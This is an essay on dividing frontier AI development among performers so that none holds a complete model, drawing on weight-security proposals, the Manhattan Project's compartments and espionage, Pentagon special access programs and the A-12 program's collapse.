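# Compartmentalizing Frontier AI Development So That No Single Performer Holds a Complete Capability

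## What there is to divide in a frontier AI project

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person or organization knows only its own part. Governments use it for weapons programs and intelligence sources, and companies use it for recipes and chip designs. In frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), many people and organizations would help build a model, but none would end up with all of it. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what a frontier AI project consists of. Some parts are easy to divide, but the finished model is a computer file, which is very easy to copy.

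A fried-chicken chain with a secret seasoning illustrates the basic terms. One supplier blends half of the spices, another blends the rest, and the chain's own plant mixes the two powders and tastes the result. Each half of the recipe is a compartment, meaning a defined body of information open only to people on its own access list, whatever their general clearance. The list is drawn up by need to know, the rule that people get only the information their tasks require. The truck driver, for example, learns the powder's weight but not its ingredients. Each supplier is a performer, an organization that does part of a funded program's work. The plant is the integrator, which assembles the parts and tests the whole. It is also the obvious weak spot, since both powders pass through it.

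### From data to a working model

Making a model begins with data: text, code, images, and worked problems that human experts or other models write for the purpose. Staff collect the data, remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the mix, producing a dataset and a set of filtering rules. The people who clean the data have to see it. Almost nobody else needs to, although researchers will want summary statistics and a sample.

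Other researchers work on algorithms, which include the network's architecture, the procedure that trains it, and the order of the training data. They try ideas on small models, check whether the gains hold up as the models grow, and drop most of them. They produce training code, a long list of settings, and knowledge of what failed, which may be as valuable as the rest. This work is harder to compartmentalize than data because two techniques that each help alone can cancel out when combined, so somebody has to know about both.

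Computing power comes from a cluster, often of tens of thousands of chips that have to stay synchronized for weeks. Its operators need to know the size of the job, its schedule and which machines have failed, but not what the job is for. But their machines hold the data, the code and the model in usable form, so only rules and encryption keep the operators from finding out.

Pretraining combines data, algorithms and computing power. The cluster runs a stretch of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training code then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the true next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. The team in charge has to start, stop and monitor the run, but hardly anyone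 has a reason to open the model file.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations, on human ratings of its answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. They produce a changed version of the same file, along with the tasks and scoring systems they used to change it. They don't need the pretraining data, but they have to run the model constantly and see what it does.

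The need for the whole model is clearest in testing. Evaluators measure and report what the model can do and what harm it could cause. Half of a model has no abilities to measure, so testers need to query the complete model, and some tests also require access to its internals. Deployment then puts copies of the model on servers, often in several data centers. Users see only its answers, but the servers together hold the whole model.

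### One file, and what people carry in their heads

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them and has suitable software and hardware can run the model. To see why they concentrate so much, it helps to write down what pretraining does. Call the weights w and the training text x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The training code computes a loss, the average surprise at each true next token:

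L(w) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_w(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

It then moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Developers use more elaborate versions of this step, but the structure is the same. The data affect w through x, the researchers' ideas affect it through the form of p_w and the update rule, and the cluster's work affects it through the number of steps. A thief who takes w therefore gets the benefit of every earlier stage without performing any of them.

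A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can move in under half an hour. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the model takes about two. If the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, a thief could generate about 60 trillion before spending as much on computing as the developer spent on training, and would have paid nothing for data, salaries or failed experiments. The chicken comparison fails here because someone who steals a jar of seasoning can use it only until it runs out.

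An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train. It may exist as a few lines of code, a page in an internal document, or something a researcher remembers, so these insights, unlike model weights, can't all be stolen in one theft or locked in one vault. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this contrast central to his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, two years of secrets would be worth as much as a cluster ten times as large, and four years of secrets as much as one a hundred times as large. He also thought the insights needed protection sooner than the weights did. In his view, stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to build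 it would not have helped China much, whereas stealing a model that could do AI research would give China the means to develop the next methods.

Few people in a frontier lab seem to need the model weights or the key details of any given breakthrough. Sella Nevo, who led the think tank RAND's study of weight security and its ladder of security levels, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the labs would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. *Situational Awareness* estimates that "only dozens" of people per lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, while thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets. Both estimates are informed guesses, not counts, but if they are anywhere near right, the labs could tighten access without stopping work. Weights are still hard to divide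 because anyone who obtains them has the entire model. The difficulty with insights is that, although each is only a fragment, someone can pass one on in an hour's conversation.

### Theft, possession and secrecy

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" tend to conflate several aims that General Leslie Groves pursued together in the original. These aims need to be considered separately because a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

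One aim is to stop an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, from stealing the capability. Guards, background checks and air-gapped computers (machines with no connection to outside networks) provide most of this protection. A lab could prevent all such theft and still hold the entire model itself.

Keeping any one performer from having the capability is a different problem, because the performer is now the party to guard against. A contractor might sell what it built, use it for its own ends, or be acquired by an owner the government would never have hired. Never giving the contractor some necessary part might protect against these risks, whereas securing its building would not. The program wouldn't have to keep this arrangement secret and could publish the name of every performer and what each one does.

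Cover stories, unlisted sites and concealed budgets can also hide a program's existence. According to AI Frontiers, Los Alamos appeared on no map when families began arriving in 1943. Hiding a frontier AI program would probably be harder, because large data centers draw conspicuous amounts of electricity and their owners need land, permits and a great many chips from a few suppliers.

The aims can also conflict. Adding performers gives a spy more offices and employees to approach, even if each yields only a piece. Hiding the program's existence shuts out some of the auditors who might notice one performer gathering more than its share.

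### Who wants a single project, and who doubts it

The best-known official proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work. The commission's concrete requests included multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data center companies, which sounds more like a very large procurement program than a central laboratory. Still, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark and argues that nuclear analogies lead AI policy astray.

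In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his case on the risk of theft. He wanted air-gapped data centers for both training and running models, researchers working inside secure government-style facilities, "rigid information siloing", and approval from several people before any code runs. He argued that companies could not manage this alone. He cited a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash effort, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the odds to single digits. The exact odds shouldn't carry much weight because they are one unnamed person's judgment, but other evidence supports the general claim. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites RAND's finding that keeping weights from well-resourced states may be impossible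 without government help. She takes no side on whether centralizing is wise, but she sketches a legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept certain contracts and direct the supply of materials and services. A government project might use these powers to take up the computing power that private frontier training needs, though lawyers dispute whether the act stretches that far.

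The most careful doubts are in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note that concludes, with many caveats, against centralization. It finds no clear answer on whether centralization would reduce the risk of theft. A single project has fewer security systems to get wrong and more money to spend on them. It is also a much more valuable target, so attacks may come earlier and be more intense, and a big enough project could have more staff and buildings to attack than several small ones combined. The note tentatively suggests that merging projects would do more to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

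The note leans against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose its wrongdoing, would leave everyone else with worse access to advanced AI, and would be closer to the government. Its charter could include checks and balances, but these would be policy, and the project could drop them once it had become enormously powerful. I find this the hardest of the note's arguments to answer. It is directly relevant to dividing work among performers, because a project can be excellent at keeping out spies and still leave one organization with the whole capability.

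Others object or agree on broader political grounds. Adam Thierer rejects any state direction of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) thinks the danger lies in leaving AI with its current owners.

### Many performers on the ARPA model

A government that wants neither one giant project nor a free-for-all could also copy the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which the Pentagon founded in 1958 and which runs no laboratories of its own. A program manager, who usually stays only a few years, picks a technical goal, breaks it into tasks and contracts them out to companies, universities and laboratories. The manager then checks progress and moves money toward whatever works. For the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, the firm Bolt Beranek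 and Newman built the switching computers, the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the traffic, and the Stanford Research Institute kept the directory.

Those performers talked to each other freely. An ARPA-style contract divides labor, and dividing knowledge as well requires access lists. For a frontier model, one performer could prepare data, another could work on the training procedure and a third could run the cluster, with only the manager's office seeing how the pieces fit. This arrangement covers the work up to the training run, but once a model has been trained by any ordinary method, somebody holds the file containing all its weights.

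### What the US government has in place

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a US government project to build its own frontier model, though a well-hidden project would leave none either. The government's publicly known involvement consists of research funding, voluntary review and procurement.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest match to the ARPA pattern. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications, with 342 participating institutions. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The federal government can therefore run a program with hundreds of performers. But the mission's purpose is to use AI in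 science, and its projects are not separate parts of one secret model.

Government oversight of the companies' own models is mostly voluntary. A June 2026 order requests up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but it gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal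 efforts, rather than a laboratory. Its first job is a report on risks and opportunities, due within 120 days (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

The Pentagon's new name for its AI office is also easy to misread. On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, following a September order that makes "super intelligence" the official federal term for all AI. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's job is to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly. It supports the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir built, and existing programs continue as before. The office has become less open since the change. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger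 after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that its website now lists only two officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. Withholding these details does not show that the office is secretly training a model.

The War Department has announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The companies build complete models before the government deploys them, which is the opposite of compartmentalization. A program meant to keep any performer from holding a complete capability would have to take something away from companies that already have one, or build separately from them.

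## How the Manhattan Project divided its knowledge, and with what results

In the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that made the first atomic bombs, the US government divided the work among many performers and told very few of them what they were building. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that it directly employed 120,000 people at its peak. The historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that maybe 1 percent of the staff knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of his book on nuclear secrecy. That would be about 1,200 people at peak employment.

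### Groves's rules

The uranium work was compartmentalized before Groves took command. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the practice to June 1940, when a civilian research committee that had adopted the armed services' security rules took over the work. The Army then extended compartmentalization from research laboratories to almost everything the project did, and postwar law made much of the system permanent.

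The Army applied the need-to-know rule strictly. As far as possible, employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Groves later summarized his policy as letting each man know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

Officials applied the same thinking to purchasing. They broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that anyone who saw some of the sheets would learn little about the whole. They required manufacturers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so no supplier could easily guess the purpose from its own share. At one uranium plant in Tennessee, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

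Badge colors marked levels of access. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers, metallurgical workers and low-level engineers generally wore red or blue badges. The top scientists and engineers wore white badges and usually knew that the project was building a bomb.

Laboratories that needed each other's results had to agree in writing on what they could share. One of the most important agreements covered Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on plutonium and nuclear reactors (then called piles). Groves settled the terms in June 1943 with Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Information could pass only if it would benefit the work at both laboratories. This rule was stricter than need to know, because it barred facts that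 would have helped only one of them. The agreement listed permitted and forbidden subjects, with production piles, weapons and schedules among the forbidden ones. It also named the people who could exchange information and limited them to formal reports, secret letters and visits. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Anyone who wanted to share something outside an agreement had to ask Groves or his district engineer.

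Very few people had an overview of the whole project. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about all of it, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant could go directly to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, as Groves did. Groves put little in writing because anything on paper "became a security hazard", as he said in an interview in the Nuclear Museum's collection.

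Rank alone did not entitle anyone to know about the project. Stimson and Bush briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June, and only because the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. Harry Truman learned the secret after he became president. Groves made one exception to the restrictions on communication. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly, bypassing the usual channels.

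### Why the work came apart so easily

Physics made Groves's task easier. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemical properties and is only slightly heavier. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) explains that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible only if someone could separate it from the heavier isotope and concentrate enough of it in one place. The separation took enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a government city that grew to 78,000 people. The other possible fuel, plutonium, came from reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

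The Manhattan Project's compartments followed divisions that already existed in the work. Oak Ridge and Hanford each made a different bomb material but had no bomb design, while Los Alamos had designs but depended on the other two sites for nearly all of its bomb material. Some of the sites were more than a thousand miles apart, and they needed different skills, so most workers had no professional reason to talk to people at the other sites.

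Los Alamos integrated the project's work. Groves told the senators that the laboratory developed the bomb, did some of the final processing of the material from the two plants, and assembled the pieces. By July 1945 one site therefore held a complete capability, but it had only the material the plants had shipped. Groves said there was enough for a test on July 16 and for a bomb that could have been ready to drop on July 31, and that before the test "we did not have enough". If the laboratory had acted on its own, it would have had to stop once it used up the material on hand.

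### The Los Alamos exception

Oppenheimer told Groves that technical progress required letting the scientists talk freely across their specialties. Groves allowed much of this. The leaders of the research divisions met at regular colloquia to share problems and suggestions, and anyone with a white badge could attend. Plutonium production and uranium separation could proceed for months with little communication between them, but bomb designers needed to talk because a bomb's explosives, metal parts and nuclear behavior all constrain one another, and a change to one can ruin the rest.

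Shapin writes that Oppenheimer won this battle, but the win applied only inside Los Alamos, a remote site where censors read the mail and armed guards stood at the gate. Counterintelligence agents accompanied Oppenheimer almost continuously. The exchange agreements still applied outside the site, and both Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller worried that Los Alamos had too little contact with the laboratories doing related work. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, found even the freer regime too restrictive and left after about a month. He said the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

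The exception also shows how much the arrangement depended on Oppenheimer. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and listed replacing him as soon as possible among the options. Groves instead ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared without delay, whatever the file contained, because he considered him absolutely essential. Compartments could restrict what a machinist knew, but Oppenheimer needed to know about most of the parts to fit them together, and there was nobody Groves would rather trust with that knowledge.

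### What leaked, and from where

Manhattan Project counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, according to the project's own history, as cited in the Federation of American Scientists post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. They also took corrective action on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secrets and investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage.

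Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into sermons by several Protestant clergymen in the South about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced them to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total number of leaks is hard to interpret. A project with over 100,000 workers and a large staff of investigators will generate many cases, and the number depends on how hard the investigators looked as well as how much people talked.

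The count also missed the worst losses. The internal history, written in 1944, asserted that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information" to spies. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this from a page that the Energy Department had accidentally left out when it declassified the rest. The same page includes praise for agents who posed as electricians and gamblers, and for one who worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Yet Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, as *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out.

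At least three people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, passed on extensive information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he volunteered to spy in 1944, ran experiments on the implosion system, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and of several ways to purify the metal. Neither man appears to have known about the other, so the head of the Soviet project could check one report against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely resembled the American plutonium bomb that Fuchs and Hall had described. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, had much less access and contributed less.

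Openness at Los Alamos may have helped Soviet spies learn how to build the bomb. The two most damaging spies worked there, where knowledge was least divided, and the National Counterintelligence Center judges that Soviet espionage at Los Alamos yielded more useful information than anywhere else on the project. Soviet agents had also found sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, so they weren't ignoring the other sites.

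But the bomb was designed at Los Alamos. Hall worked on implosion there and would have needed to know about it under even the strictest rules. Free discussion probably broadened what he and Fuchs could report, though nobody can say by how much. Compartmentalization also doesn't identify disloyal scientists. Fuchs had clearance and a good reason to know most of what he passed on, and his colleagues were entirely surprised when his spying was revealed.

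The separation between sites worked better. Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, which was done at Hanford. According to Wellerstein, many scientists at one site were not allowed to know where the others were, and the physicist Katharine Way was one of the few whose work took them to Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. A spy could still give away the contents of his own compartment, and Los Alamos was a very large one that contained the bomb's design. This is moderately encouraging for a program worried about a single performer holding a complete capability, but for one worried about spies it mostly shows that the size and contents of each compartment matter more than the number of compartments.

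### Did secrecy cost eighteen months?

The best-known estimate of how long compartmentalization delayed the bomb comes from Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped draft Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. On December 10, 1945, he told the Senate committee that the delay was eighteen months, according to Leviero's New York Times account of the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard said that the Americans had failed to put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment". His best guess was that the bomb could have been ready in the spring of 1944.

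He said American scientists should have realized by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. British scientists, who worked without such compartments, reached that conclusion first and told Washington in mid-1941. Had the Americans realized it in 1940, he argued, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

By Szilard's own dates, the missed insight accounts for about nine months. The other nine would have to come from slow decisions afterward or from later delays, and he gave only scattered examples of those, such as security rules that kept Americans from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process. The Americans also faced obstacles other than compartments in 1940. Gosling notes that they had no enriched uranium to test whether uranium-235 would sustain the fast chain reaction that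 a bomb requires. Enrico Fermi, who was leading the work on chain reactions, still had little interest in bombs in the spring of 1941. Szilard could fairly reply that the British had no enriched samples either and answered the question about uranium-235 on paper.

Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, told an Army captain taking notes to get a transcript to General Groves in case he wanted to rebut it. Groves had given much of his answer twelve days earlier. "The whole bomb depended on when we could get the material," he testified, and he recalled that Los Alamos had been only three days late in having everything else ready. In retrospect he went further and argued that compartments had sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity.

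Szilard's charge was that compartments had kept the country from seeing that it should start the separation plants, and this argument doesn't answer it. If the supply of material set the schedule, starting the plants earlier would have produced the bomb sooner. Groves did not impose those compartments, since the Army took over only in 1942. Los Alamos finished almost on time, but it had permission to ignore his rule internally, so its punctuality can't show that the rule was harmless.

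Historians have tended to play down the question. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) argues that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of the project's many critical components. Wellerstein likewise warns that fascination with Los Alamos spies leads people to overrate the laboratory's work and underrate that of places like Oak Ridge. If Goldberg and Wellerstein are right, how freely the physicists could talk affected the schedule less than physicists tend to suppose, at least once construction had begun. The question remains open for 1940 and 1941, when there were no factories yet and the work still lacked an essential idea.

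Szilard's estimate of an eighteen-month delay is best treated as a guess by an interested party. He and Groves loathed each other, and Groves later called him "a distinct menace to our success" in an interview held by the Nuclear Museum. But other witnesses who had less of a quarrel with Groves also thought the policy was harmful. Compton asked in December 1942 for more people exempt from compartments. James Franck, a physicist who conceded after the war that the Army had to be unrelenting, still spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. British officials found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from an ally, and at Oak Ridge it kept workers from knowing how much enriched uranium they could safely store together. Some delay is very likely, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

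### A bomb and a file

The Manhattan Project kept most performers from holding a complete capability for three years, which makes it look attractive as a precedent for AI. How much of that success carries over depends on what produced it, and the need for fissile material accounted for a large part.

Uranium-235 and plutonium existed in small, countable amounts, so if someone had stolen enough for a bomb, Los Alamos would have noticed the loss. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never find out. Wellerstein, quoted by Shapin, writes that "Facts and plans both transmit easily and are concealed easily", while thousands of tons of ore and the plants to process it are not easy to move or hide. Weights move as easily as plans but are worth about as much as the finished material.

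The factories gave a second layer of protection, because no spy could steal a reactor from Hanford. Wellerstein describes the project as having created "an entirely new industry". The AI equivalent is the data center full of chips, which is also hard to steal. But a thief with the weights can skip training and needs chips only to run the model. A country with few chips could run only a few copies, but that is a much smaller obstacle than the Soviet Union faced in 1945, when it had the bomb's design but no plutonium.

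Groves told the senators he thought that if he had to start again without factories, but with the same authority and everything the project had learned, he could produce a bomb in probably two years, against almost three the first time. By that estimate, complete knowledge of how to build the bomb would save about a third of the time. The Soviet Union, with partial knowledge from its spies, needed four years after the war. A thief who had a frontier model's weights and the chips to run it would not have to wait years to use it. The thief could also check that the weights were real by asking the model a few hard questions, without needing a second spy to confirm it.

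A bomb design is closer to an algorithmic insight than to model weights. A competent rival who obtained a design or an insight would know what to build but would still have to build it. Within days of Hiroshima, the US government published an outline of the bomb's physics and the project's organization, in a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The government reasoned that the contents were already known, would soon come out, or weren't essential for building a bomb. An AI developer might release a general account of its methods for the same reasons and keep the details in compartments, but it could not do this with the weights, because releasing them would leave nothing to withhold.

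Groves's arrangement limited even the integrator, and this is the hardest part to copy. Los Alamos had all the knowledge it needed to make bombs, yet Oak Ridge and Hanford could have ended its production by stopping their shipments. The performers who supply data, code and computing power for an AI model cannot stop the integrator this way after training, because an integrator with a complete set of weights needs nothing more from them to make as many copies as it has hardware to run.

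## Special access programs and intelligence compartments

The Manhattan Project worked out its compartments as it went along. The Pentagon now has standing rules for compartmentalizing secret work, and a secret AI program would probably start from them. A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with stricter access controls than its classification level normally requires. The Department of Defense directive *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows officials to use these controls where a law requires them, or where the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classified handling isn't enough.

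### How a program starts

SAPs come in tiers. Umbrellas group related secrets and contain compartments, which contain sub-compartments. If the Navy invented a radar-absorbing paint, the umbrella might cover stealth, the compartment might cover coatings, and the sub-compartment might cover the recipe for this paint. Access to one tier normally includes the tiers below it, so an admiral admitted to the umbrella could read the recipe. A chemist admitted only to the sub-compartment could not read about other coatings.

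To protect the paint, the Navy asks the Pentagon's SAP central office to open a project. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), an instruction issued alongside the directive, then gives the Navy 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary classification isn't enough, and list the conditions for ending the special protection. A working group of SAP officials judges whether the paint fits into an existing program, needs a new one, or doesn't qualify. If there is no decision within 210 days, the project goes to termination unless the Navy has obtained a waiver.

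The deputy secretary of defense approves new umbrellas and any program for "new and novel" information. The central office's director can approve other compartments if the working group agrees. Both kinds of addition are supposed to be rare, since the Pentagon prefers to put new secrets into existing programs. Every year a committee under the deputy secretary reviews all the programs and asks whether each still needs special protection.

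### Who gets in

A person can gain access only if someone already in the program nominates them. The nominee must have a need to know, hold the right clearance, pass the program's personnel checks, and be likely to contribute to the work or its oversight. The directive limits access to the fewest people necessary.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) describes how people gain access. The nominee answers a security questionnaire and enrolls in continuous vetting, which checks for new problems between background investigations. Security staff review the answers, a program manager confirms the need to know, and a designated official decides whether to grant access. An approved nominee then signs an agreement and is briefed on the program's secrets. Polygraph tests may be given at random, and anyone who refuses one loses access immediately, but officials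 may not admit or reject a person based on a polygraph alone. Some programs also limit how many people can have access, and the people who run the computers count toward that limit.

A contractor's employees may enter only the programs listed on a security form attached to the contract. The main contractor needs the program security officer's approval before telling a subcontractor anything secret. Early conversations with a possible subcontractor must stay general and can't reveal which agency is buying or what the work is. A company needs specific written permission to use SAP information in its own research. When the contract ends, the company has to account for all the material and may keep only what the government authorizes in writing.

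These rules control which people see which information, but they don't keep one company from seeing all of it. The government can list a contractor for an entire portfolio of programs. A program would have to add its own rule to keep any single performer from holding a complete capability.

### What the public and Congress hear

The government admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps its details classified. It conceals the existence of an unacknowledged SAP from everyone without authorized access. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress.

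Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires those reports. Each year the secretary has to give the defense committees a description of each program, its milestones and its costs. The Pentagon also has to notify the committees of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. These rules cover both acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. Members of the defense committees and a few of their professional staff can get access to both kinds. The intelligence committees see only the SAPs that the Pentagon has designated as intelligence-related.

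For a waived program, the secretary gives the information to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. The Department of Defense instruction extends access to each committee's staff directors and one security manager. Everyone else in Congress needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. A handful of busy politicians therefore oversee the program with very little expert help. Contractors can't easily provide that help, since the directive forbids them to give SAP material to Congress without the central office's approval.

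### Intelligence compartments

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is US intelligence information handled in formal compartments, usually to protect the sources and methods used to collect it. A special access program, by contrast, often protects something the government is building or planning to use, such as an aircraft. Intercepted communications and satellite imagery fall under different SCI control systems, which have further compartments for the most sensitive sources. The director of national intelligence sets the SCI rules for the whole government, so a State Department analyst and an Air Force officer can have access to the same compartment. They read the material in accredited rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs).

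An AI development program would resemble a SAP more than an SCI compartment. SCI rules would also apply if its training data included intercepts or agents' reports, because a model trained on such material might repeat it to users outside the compartment.

### The A-12

An access list can also exclude the people who are supposed to notice when a program is failing. The Navy's A-12 was a carrier-based stealth attack plane meant to replace the aging A-6. The Pentagon ordered it in 1984 and ran it as a special access program from the beginning. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion, with the first flight due in June 1990. The contractors had to pay any costs above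 the ceiling.

A design review in August 1989 found serious technical problems, but the contractors didn't report how these would affect cost and schedule. A Navy cost analyst had already noted in July that the contract could end about $200 million over its ceiling. The Air & Space Forces Association's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) recounts that the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, used a lower estimate in his reports to superiors. In October the Pentagon comptroller's office projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay. Its draft never reached the deputy secretary, because the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed with it.

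Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989, including the A-12. All this time the contractors were sending the Navy monthly cost reports, which the Navy forwarded every quarter to Cheney's own department, where they stayed under special access rules. Gary Christle, the deputy director for cost management there, got to see them for the first time in late March 1990. Within a day or two he concluded that the contract would finish at least $1 billion over its ceiling, and he said that the evidence was easy to see. (The inspector general's account also credits him with finding a delay of at least a year. The Pentagon's research director replied that the analysis contained no schedule assessment at all.)

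Christle's estimate came up in two briefings with Cheney, but only as a program risk and without much emphasis. Betti sought reassurance from the contractors' executives and accepted it. He later explained that he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program was doing well.

About a week later the contractors admitted to Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld suggested a frank briefing for the Navy's acquisition chief, Gerald Cann. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take Cann a problem without a solution, so Elberfeld did not mention the likely overrun at a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production planes. The Navy ordered them on May 31 for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that they could not absorb the overrun.

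The Navy's inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. Beach found that the contractors should have reported their rising costs, and he faulted Elberfeld, Calvert and the head of Naval Air Systems Command. The inspector general accepted these findings and added that Betti had not been skeptical enough, but she found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's department had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate.

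The Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991, after Cheney asked what it would cost to finish and nobody could tell him. No A-12 had flown. The government had spent just under $3 billion of the $6.7 billion Congress had appropriated for the program, according to the General Accounting Office's *Naval Aviation* (1991). The contractors had spent $3.88 billion on development, $1.2 billion more than the $2.68 billion they had been paid, according to a 2011 Supreme Court opinion quoted in Courthouse News' *High Court Treats State Secrets With Kid Gloves*.

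### How much of it was secrecy?

The A-12 was 8,000 pounds overweight because its contractors had too little experience with the composite materials it needed, not because of secrecy. They allowed nine months from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal, and had accepted a fixed price for work whose cost was very hard to predict. They were also competing to build an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst told the Air & Space Forces Association that they withheld technologies from each other that could have helped the A-12.

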